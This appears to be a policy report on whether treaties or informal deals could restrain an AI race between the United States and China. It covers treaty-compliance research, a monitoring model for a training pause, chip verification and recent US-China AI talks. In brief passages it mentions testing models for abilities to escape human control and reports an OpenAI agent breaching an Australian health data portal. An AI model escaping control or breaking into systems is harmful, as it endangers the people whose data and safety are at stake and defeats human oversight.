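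Downs and colleagues expect deeper treaties to need stronger enforcement, because their members gain more by cheating. In their model of two countries with 100% tariffs, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to support a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. This fits the history of trade. When governments accepted deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it much easier for an injured state to get permission to retaliate. Most of the arms treaties Downs and colleagues examine were shallow, including SALT II, which would have let each side's stock of nuclear weapons grow by at least half.

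### The dispute over Article VIII

The best-known attempt to measure a treaty's effect concerns Article VIII of the agreement that set up the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A state that accepts it promises not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports and interest on foreign loans, or access to the foreign currency needed to make them. Members can delay acceptance indefinitely but cannot withdraw it afterwards. The IMF gives no direct reward for accepting and rarely punishes a breach.

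Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used about 3,100 yearly observations of 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. In the raw data, countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, and the others did so in 76%. Much of that gap arises because richer and more stable economies are more likely to accept the obligation and less likely to need restrictions. To account for this, Simmons controlled for growth, the balance of payments, swings in import and export prices, and how recently the country had last used restrictions. For otherwise similar countries, the estimated probability of a restriction was 69% with the legal commitment and 87% without it.

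The commitment seemed to matter most just after a country had removed its restrictions. It lowered the probability of a new restriction by 27 percentage points two years after the last one, but made almost no difference by the sixth year. Simmons thinks governments complied mainly to keep the confidence of investors and traders, who could take their business elsewhere. Governments were also much more likely to break the rule when others in their region were breaking it. During the financial crisis of the late 1990s, several countries with otherwise excellent records, including Singapore and South Korea, imposed restrictions.

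Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, looked at what the same countries had done before they signed. About four years before signing, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. After controlling for economic conditions, von Stein could not distinguish countries about to sign from those that already had. The IMF usually encouraged a government to accept Article VIII only after it had removed most of its restrictions. Signing might therefore have resulted from good behaviour rather than caused it.

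Ordinary controls cannot solve this problem if the governments that sign differ from the rest in ways nobody has measured, such as how firmly their leaders believe in open markets. Von Stein used a selection model, which jointly estimates who signs and who restricts payments, and allows the same unmeasured factors to influence both. In that model, the legal commitment reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. Von Stein concluded that the treaty mostly screens, separating governments that already intend to comply from those that do not. If the conditions that led a state to sign changed, the legal commitment would do little to keep it complying.

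Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. A government may sign because it intends to comply, then try harder to comply in a bad year because it has signed. They also argue that von Stein's method gives unreliable estimates, and that correcting for selection explains little of the difference between the two results. To show this, they changed parts of the calculation separately.

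| Calculation, for a country one year past its last restriction | Estimated effect of the commitment |
|---|---|
| Simmons's method | 26 points |
| Simmons's method with a slightly different probability formula | 22 points |
| Simmons's method with von Stein's way of controlling for time | 12 points |
| Von Stein's method without the correction for selection | 16 points |
| Von Stein's method with the correction | 13 points |

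The choice of how to control for time changed the answer more than the correction for selection did, even though that choice has no bearing on whether law matters. This is a good reason to distrust any single figure from this literature.

Simmons and Hopkins then tried to match each country that signed with one that did not but had a similar economy and the same recent record of restrictions. They found acceptable matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories. The commitment reduced restrictions by about 18 points in the year of signing and 24 points in the year after, but the margins of error were wide. The true effect in the second year could plausibly have been anywhere from 4 to 43 points.

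Matching works only if researchers have measured everything important. Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) show why in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, using an experiment on American voters. Researchers used matching to compare people who were listed to receive a telephone call but never got one with similar people who were not listed. Being on the list appeared to change turnout by more than five points, which is impossible because nobody had called either group. Braumoeller and colleagues then reanalysed the Article VIII data with a method that allows for unmeasured differences but makes weaker mathematical assumptions than von Stein's. They found that the treaty both screened and constrained states, and that its constraining effect was smaller than Simmons had estimated but lasted much longer.

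None of these estimates isolates what happens after a government's interests change. *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren, 2009) comes closer. It treats a shift to the left or right in a country's executive as a change in national preferences, and finds that such shifts affect whether the country keeps its legal commitments to open capital markets. So the next government's preferences still matter after a binding promise, though the promise may make a breach less likely.

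### Reciprocity in war

The laws of war are a harder test, because the states are trying to defeat each other. James Morrow, in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), studied compliance in wars between states from 1900 to 1991, across several areas of law including the treatment of prisoners, the bombing of cities and the use of chemical weapons. Each side's conduct tended to follow the other's, and this reciprocity was stronger when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Compliance was worse where individual soldiers could break the rules, as with prisoners and civilians, than where commanders controlled the weapon, as with poison gas.

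Joint ratification may strengthen reciprocity because it gives both sides the same standard for judging each other's conduct. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, explains that in Morrow's account precise rules make clear what is forbidden and limit how far the injured side may retaliate. A rule that only one side has accepted cannot do this, because neither side can be sure what the other will treat as a breach. This fits the idea of law as a shared expectation better than the idea of law as a separate duty for each state. If duty alone were at work, a state's own ratification should matter about as much whether or not its enemy had ratified too.

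The Second World War shows both the pattern and why it is hard to explain. Germany and the Western Allies had ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners of war, and the Soviet Union had not. Fewer than one in twenty British and American prisoners died in German captivity, but more than half of the Soviet prisoners did. The Soviet failure to ratify gave German officials a legal excuse, but Nazi racial ideology and the plan to seize land in the east explain the difference much better.

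Selection is probably a smaller problem here than with Article VIII. States usually ratified these treaties in peacetime, often without knowing whom they would fight, so they could not easily choose only the promises that would suit them in a particular war. By the time the rules applied, their interests had changed greatly. Still, pairs of states that had both ratified may have been more alike, or better disciplined, than other pairs.

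### Which treaties have worked

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reviews 224 studies of treaties' effects. It found that treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature within drafters' control that was associated with better results in those latter fields.

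If Downs and colleagues are right, states accept penalties mainly when they are serious about changing their behaviour, and leave them out of treaties that require little. Treaties with enforcement mechanisms would then do better even if the mechanisms achieved nothing, so the association between enforcement and better results does not show that adding penalties would make a treaty work. It also does not separate legal obligation from enforcement, since all the agreements in the review were treaties.

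Security treaties seldom include written penalties. In *What's Left Out and Why?*, Koremenos (2012) examined a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations and found formal punishment provisions in 46% of the economic agreements but only 17% of the 47 security agreements. Even the 17% includes treaties that only let a member complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves.

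States may still punish a breach when a treaty has no clause for doing so. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no formal punishment provisions, even though a state could gain a great deal by cheating. Koremenos argues that in such cases states may leave punishment out deliberately, on the understanding that powerful members will punish cheating informally. A researcher who counts only written penalties would therefore miss some of the enforcement that matters most in security.

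### Comparing binding with non-binding promises

Most of this research compares states that joined a treaty with states that did not. Very few studies directly address whether states behave differently when they make the same promise in a different legal form, which is what a government choosing between a treaty and a political declaration needs to know.

One reason is that non-binding agreements are hard to count. Koremenos drew her sample from the UN's treaty collection, which exists for binding agreements. Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway report in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023) that non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow binding ones in American practice. Until 2023, American law did not require the government to report or publish non-binding agreements as it did binding ones. Without a full list, nobody can say what share of them governments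 keep.

The available comparisons are therefore mostly case studies. *Commitment and Compliance* (2000), edited by the lawyer Dinah Shelton, describes many non-binding norms that states have followed, in fields from the environment to arms control. Raustiala argues that a non-binding promise can sometimes achieve more than a treaty, because states may promise more when the promise is not law.

A binding 1988 protocol against acid rain in Europe required its members only to freeze their nitrogen oxide emissions. A smaller group of states also made a non-binding promise to cut theirs by 30%, and Raustiala cites detailed case studies suggesting that these states made efforts they would not have made under the freeze alone. Governments around the North Sea likewise accepted much more ambitious pollution targets in non-binding declarations than in treaties, and later wrote some of those targets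 into binding rules.

Raustiala admits that these claims depend heavily on guesses about what would otherwise have happened. The states that promised the 30% cut were presumably the keenest to reduce pollution, so selection may make non-binding promises look more effective than they are, as it does with treaties. The promises also seem to have worked best where senior officials regularly reviewed each country's progress, and perhaps among liberal democracies used to outside scrutiny. An agreement between the United States and China would have to set up such reviews, and it would not be between two liberal democracies used to that scrutiny.

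Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides at random who hears about the law. The political scientist Michael Tomz, whose work Simmons describes, told some survey respondents, but not others, that a policy would violate international law. Those who were told were much more likely to oppose the policy. This is fairly good evidence that a legal promise can increase domestic opposition to a breach. Simmons cautions that opinions in a survey do not translate easily into pressure at elections. The effect would presumably be weaker still in a country without competitive elections.

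### From many states to two

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and interest, have long objected to evidence of this kind. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) quotes the French thinker Raymond Aron's remark that "one does not judge international law by peaceful periods and secondary problems". By Aron's standard, a restriction on currency payments is a secondary problem, unlike a race for superintelligence.

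The Article VIII results are a poor guide to an AI agreement between two great powers. A government that restricted payments faced thousands of investors who could move their money, and the IMF published data on every country's restrictions. If a government secretly trained a system above an agreed limit, it would face only one rival, which might not find out. The gain from restricting payments was also temporary. The estimated fall of 13 or 24 percentage points in the chance of a restriction is an average over many countries and years, so it offers little reassurance when a single breach could be decisive.

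The wars Morrow studied are closer to the AI race, because they involve rivals and matters of life and death. Morrow's results suggest that a rule works better if both powers formally accept the same precise text. But a state that broke an AI limit might hope to gain a decisive lead before its rival could respond, whereas an army that bombs a city can expect retaliation within a week or so.

Screening may be the most useful effect to carry over, at least at the start. In the example of 100 states, an observer who knew nothing else would put the chance that a given state follows the rule at 55%, but at 76% if the state had signed. If the race is an assurance game in which each side needs to be about two-thirds sure of the other, as in the first example above, that difference is enough to turn racing into restraint, even though signing itself has changed nobody's behaviour. This works only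 if a government planning to cheat would usually avoid signing, perhaps because ratification is difficult or because members must first open their data centres to inspection. A signature would be evidence only of what the government wanted when it signed, so the rival would need fresh evidence later.

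## Whether detecting a breach matters more than legal form

A state can respond only to the breaches it finds. If one AI power secretly trains a system above an agreed limit, its rival has no reason to stop complying, take countermeasures or trust it less. Discovery can also come too late, after the secret programme has produced a decisive lead. Two governments might therefore decide to put their effort into monitoring and care little whether their agreement is a treaty. Supporters of a treaty can answer that monitoring needs law to give inspectors access, define a breach and set the consequences in advance.

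### How long a leader has to respond

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much monitoring a pause would need. In the scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop training more capable systems for 36 months. The follower advances both through its own research and by copying the leader's methods. Copying supplies 81% of its progress at first, but less as the gap closes and less remains to copy. If the leader stopped and the follower carried on, the follower would therefore need 12 months to close the six-month gap.

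Those 12 months are the response window, the time a state has to act on a rival's breach before the breach becomes decisive. At each review date during the pause, the game has four steps:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race.
2. If the follower accepts, each country pays for the monitoring and then either pauses or secretly carries on.
3. If one of them cheats, the monitoring may or may not reveal it within the window.
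4. A country that learns in time of its rival's cheating decides whether to restart its own programme.

Mutual restraint (R) is worth 2.5 to each country, undetected cheating (T) 3.2, mutual racing (P) 1, and waiting while the rival advances (S) 0.6. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. The threat to restart racing is believable because racing is worth more than waiting.

Let m be the number of findings a month that the monitoring would produce, on average, against a cheat, and let w be the window in months. The chance of finding nothing in time is e^(−mw). A cheat gets T if its rival finds nothing and P otherwise, so complying is at least as good if

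e^(−mw) × (T−P) ≤ R−P, which gives mw ≥ ln((T−P)/(R−P)).

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. For a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average.

Each country must also prefer the monitored pause to a race. Restraint is worth 1.5 more than racing to each country, and monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The smallest m that deters cheating equals this maximum when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave each country worse off than racing.

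Deterring a breach is easier than reliably catching one. At the lowest m that deters a breach at the start, a secret programme would still succeed 68% of the time. If both countries paid the most they were willing to, it would succeed about half the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. A government that wanted a lead more than its rival realised would therefore have a good chance of getting away with a secret programme.

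### Why the window shrinks when nobody cheats

In the model, both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. While the pause holds, the new chips do other work, such as serving customers, but a secret programme could use them. A programme that starts later therefore takes less time to close the capability gap, which stays the same during the pause.

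| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Lowest m that deters | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | no |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the two countries can no longer sustain the pause, even though neither has broken a promise or changed its mind about the dangers of AI. If they also stopped adding compute, the catch-up time would not shrink.

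| Change to the model | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | never starts |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |

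Matched safety research helps because it makes mutual restraint safer without making cheating more attractive. Gan assumes it would cut the risk of catastrophe under the pause from 10% to 6.8%, which raises R from 2.5 to 2.6. In the half-cost case, the model stops at month 31.8 because the pause would end before a new secret programme could catch up.

### What Gan assumes

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and assumed that the follower's time to respond to a breach by the leader is 12 months. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The dates are therefore not forecasts. The shrinking window is a more robust result because it appears in every version of the model in which a state has any time to respond.

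The window for a pause depends on more than the follower's lag. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so the pause could never start at the baseline monitoring cost, though it could at half that cost. Between two countries of equal capability, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once. A pause between them can hold until month 12.4 if only a 12-month lead is decisive, but it cannot start if a six-month lead is enough.

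The model also assumes that any overtaking is decisive. In Gan's scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the paused leader. But if the leader restarted on schedule at month 36, it would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The window matters less if only being first to build that AI counts.

A pause is also harder to enforce when racing is very dangerous. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with the scenario's own, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than race. The danger that favours a pause in Roussel and colleagues' model therefore also removes the threat of a race, which would deter cheating. That threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the pause can then hold only until month 10.4.

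### When inspection is itself a threat

Gan's monitoring cost covers resources, such as inspectors and equipment. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think this expense is usually negligible beside the cost of an arms race. They argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors might learn more than whether the state is complying. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that a rival could use the information to attack or out-arm the state. Where no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states arm. In their model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

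Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. To be sure that the programmes had ended, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons. The same office protected Saddam, and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman believe that Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the 2003 war if inspections had not endangered Saddam, but their explanation relies heavily on one motive, his fear of being overthrown.

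Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies could easily spot large hulls that took years to build. They never agreed on limits for armies and aircraft, which would have needed inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown France how weak British forces were.

During the Cold War, satellites let each superpower count the other's missile silos. Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites with making the first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, possible in 1972, after similar talks had failed in 1964. Mobile missiles were harder to spot. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections, with a sensor at a missile factory that could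 identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Most of the proposals that failed would also have been binding treaties, so legal form was not enough. But the danger that blocked agreement was not always real. Soviet leaders came to accept inspections partly because they decided that their generals were hiding incompetence rather than vital secrets.

AI seems likely to raise the same problem. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and a data centre can serve both at once. Developers also guard their methods. After a review at Anthropic's invitation, the non-profit METR reported in November 2026 that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the co-founder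 Sam McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had withheld what was driving the speed-up, partly because disclosing it could show others how to go faster.

In Gan's model, inspectors who took the leader's methods home would shorten the response window. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so faster copying would shorten it.

### What inspectors could see

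Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that verification could allow the United States and China to cooperate on a wider range of risks.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide detection into watching known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to be technically feasible. At a known site, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a declared training job to check that it gives the same result. If doubts remained, they could cut the power. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC produces almost all the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines needed to print them.

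Hidden chips are the weak point in detecting breaches of an AI agreement. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but they may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but it has identified the buildings that house only 15% of them. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could presumably do better. States might also try less obvious hiding places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could train frontier models under the sea.

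These counts suggest that Gan's main example may overstate how long the pause could hold. In it, the follower's own research moves only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, but Epoch AI attributes at least 1.1 million chips to China, over 5% of the world total. If the follower had about 7% of the leader's compute and the same six-month lag, the pause could hold only until month 8.

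Better algorithms make small sites more dangerous. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run that needs 60,000 chips today would need 10,000 in a year and fewer than 2,000 in two, well below what satellites reliably detect. A cap on training compute also misses some progress. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that training a model to reason after its main training run can add a lot of ability for relatively little compute.

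States could try to slow this by banning the research itself, but a ban would be much harder to check. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

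Researchers need far more compute to learn whether an idea works at full scale, which makes them easier to detect. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so inspectors could also interview them. Interviews will become less useful as AI systems take over the research. Of the 28 methods that Scher lists, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work seem the most promising against secret projects, and neither requires the suspected government's consent.

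### Limits built into the chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, describe equipping AI chips with a small processor, inside a tamper-resistant case, that would give other states reliable evidence of how the chips had been used. Like the sensor at the missile factory, the processor might prove compliance while revealing little else, which would ease the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. It could also block uses that an agreement forbade, such as certain training runs, so there would be no breach to punish.

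Each side would have to trust that the other had not built a secret flaw into the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor, with the device locking if the processors gave different results, or that each bloc could make the protective cases for the other's chips. Inspectors would also take some finished devices apart. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices, but only about a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100. A hundred chips would add little to a large training run, but a single compromised chip might be enough to smuggle out a powerful model.

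Older chips without the processor would still need tracking. Aarne and Petrie count informal arrangements as a form of governance, but they expect states would eventually need an international body to set the standard and watch the factories.

### What a treaty would add to monitoring

A government can admit inspectors without a treaty. In 1986, the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states adopted a non-binding document in Stockholm that let each of them inspect military activities in Europe and gave the inspected state no right to refuse. American inspectors observed a Soviet exercise the following year.

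A harder test is whether inspections continue when a government no longer wants them. Under the non-binding 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted close monitoring of its reactors and centrifuge plants but not its military bases, where Coe and Vaynman think inspectors could have gathered information for an attack. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in 2021 Iran ended the extra access it had granted voluntarily. Until 2025, inspectors kept the narrower access that a binding safeguards agreement required. Iran suspended cooperation that year after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

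The binding access lasted longer, perhaps because it was also less intrusive. But law does not guarantee access. Inspections under New START stopped almost six years before the treaty expired. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but Scher notes that none has ever done so.

Defining a breach requires a precise text, and a non-binding text can be precise. SALT II's launcher limits were just as exact without legal force. But an informal arrangement may still need law inside each country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo explains that the US and Chinese governments would first have to require companies to report serious AI incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments have yet to explain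 how they would monitor compliance with their recent understanding on human control of military AI.

Domestic law could also leave inspectors fewer breaches to find. Scher speculatively estimates that criminalizing frontier AI research would cut it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. A government could pass such a law to carry out either a treaty or an informal deal, though a treaty might make the law harder to repeal.

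A treaty can set the response to a breach in advance, but a badly drafted one could slow that response. The Vienna Convention lets a state suspend a two-party treaty after a serious breach, but requires three months' notice except in cases of special urgency. If restarting took three months in Gan's model, the pause could hold only until about month 7. Drafters could avoid the delay by letting the injured side resume training as soon as inspectors reported a breach. Under a non-binding deal, the injured side could resume without such a clause, though the two sides might still argue about whether a breach had occurred.

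Gan's model can also show how much the legal penalty, L, might add. If a cheat pays it only when its rival finds out in time, the condition for complying becomes

mw ≥ ln((T−P+L)/(R−P+L)).

If the penalty L is 0.5, the critical window falls from 6.89 months to 5.4, and the pause can hold until about month 26, roughly as long as with matched safety research. The same penalty would let a pause begin even if monitoring cost twice as much, though the pause would hold only until about month 4. Without monitoring, no penalty would work. An L of 5 would shrink the critical window to less than two months, so even weak monitoring would be enough. But a penalty that large is twice the value of restraint, and other states would have trouble imposing it on a great power.

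## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, and the forms others propose

The United States and China have never agreed on a limit for frontier AI, so there is no breach for a legal penalty to deter. Between November 2024 and November 2026, their leaders reached two understandings about human control of weapons, set up a dialogue on AI and announced a channel for reporting incidents.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

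President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, but they signed nothing and did not define human control or say how to verify it. The statement required little of the United States, which had adopted the same policy in 2022. If China's leaders also had no wish to hand launch decisions to a machine, the two governments were recording a coincidence of interest.

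After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start an official dialogue on AI (Sheehan, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI alongside trade in New York on 20 September (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called their discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

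Xi then paid a state visit to Washington. When it ended on 25 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet again by November, and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use the term. Xinhua announced the same two results in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) but used the term "artificial intelligence".

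The incident channel is the most concrete of these results, but neither government has said which incidents it would cover. Experts told VOA that it might be used to report an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, urged the two sides to start by agreeing on a definition of an AI accident, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Both would gain from using the same definition, so this step resembles a coordination game. But a report could also reveal what a secret system can do, which gives a government a reason to withhold the incidents its rival most wants to know about. The government may also not know about an incident itself. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian health data portal in June 2026, and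 Information Age reported that Australia's government learned of it only in September.

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, suggested that they then discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Taiwan's United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next round, but it is unclear whether it took place. No announcement of a meeting or a result seems to have followed, and in early December Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear.

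Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese account, reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. But Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that China's foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems, and that nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the overall operation.

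A private assurance can bind a state, just as a public one can. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in conversation. But the minister had written down what he said. An American official described the Shenzhen understanding on television, and the Chinese account left it out, so a court would have little evidence that either president meant to create a legal duty.

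Trump added on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what these would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### Why none of this slows development

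The Lima and Shenzhen understandings concern what armed forces do with AI. The dialogue is for exchanging information, and the channel is for reporting accidents. A developer in either country could train a system ten times larger without contradicting any of these arrangements. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

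The United States has taken one step that slows AI development, but it acted alone and against China. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. In Goldsmith and Posner's terms this is coercion, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The limits may make mutual restraint harder to negotiate, because a country that is behind partly for lack of chips could see a joint freeze as a way of keeping it behind.

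China's government has rejected American calls to slow AI development, even as its minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including one to the regime's own security (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. According to VOA, he argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

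The dialogue also depends on the trade talks it is part of. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and a new dispute over tariffs could interrupt the discussion of AI. Norman and Trachtman would see a possible benefit in this link, because a state that values the trade deal has more to lose by breaking a promise about AI. Sheehan mainly worries that China might offer to do more on safety in exchange for chips and then do it half-heartedly.

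A binding text would not necessarily slow development either. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, obliges ratifying states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. But parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use. Parties report on what they have done and consult each other, but have agreed no penalties. The United States signed under Biden but has not ratified, and China has not signed. A government that thought it could win a race safely could ratify the convention and still start the largest training run yet.

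### Six proposals

Sheehan, of the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and the two share what they learn. *AI Dialogue with China*, published by the free-market think tank R Street Institute just before the Beijing summit, argues that the United States should talk with China but sign no agreement. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing AI development in two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and its sequel in November.

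The other three proposals would place limits on states. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan tested, the leading country and its nearest follower stop training more capable systems for three years. Scher and co-authors drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). In *Treaty-Following AI*, Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi propose AI agents that follow their users' instructions unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty.

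| Proposal | Legal form | Verification | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheehan | none for now | none, though officials learn about each other's methods | none |
| R Street Institute | voluntary norms | none | none |
| Amodei | national law binding companies | outside tests and evaluators inside companies | the government blocks the training run |
| Plan A, as Gan models it | makes no difference to the result | a search for secret programmes | the other side resumes training |
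| Scher and co-authors | treaty | chip tracking, inspections and intelligence | pressure, and force as a last resort |
| Maas and Olasunkanmi | treaty | evidence of which agents a state is using | the agent refuses the order |

### How much a change of belief would matter

Roussel and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how strong a government's incentive to leave a pause would be if it came to believe it could win safely. Suppose two evenly matched states have both paused, and each values a safe win at 1 and losing control at −3. If racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, neither wants to race alone. But a government that lowers its estimate below about 10% does want to, so it need not believe that racing is completely safe. If it puts the risk at zero, racing alone is worth 0.82 to it and the pause 0.50, so it would take a penalty of 0.32, about a third of the value of a safe win,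 to keep it in the pause.

The same belief affects a country differently depending on whether it is ahead or behind. With a lead of 0.2, racing alone raises the frontrunner's chance of winning by only 9 percentage points, so a penalty of 0.09 would deter it. Racing alone raises the laggard's chance by 26 points, so deterring the laggard would take a penalty of 0.26. These figures assume a temporary pause. Under a permanent ban, the frontrunner could not win by waiting, so it would have much more reason to leave the agreement.

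### Talking without promising

Under Sheehan's approach, each government would make AI safer whatever the other does, because an accident would hurt its own country. Binding agreements would be a bonus. The two governments would share ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or escaping human control. China could also explain how it has run mandatory registration and testing of models. The sharing would favour safety over capability. Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, even with an adversary.

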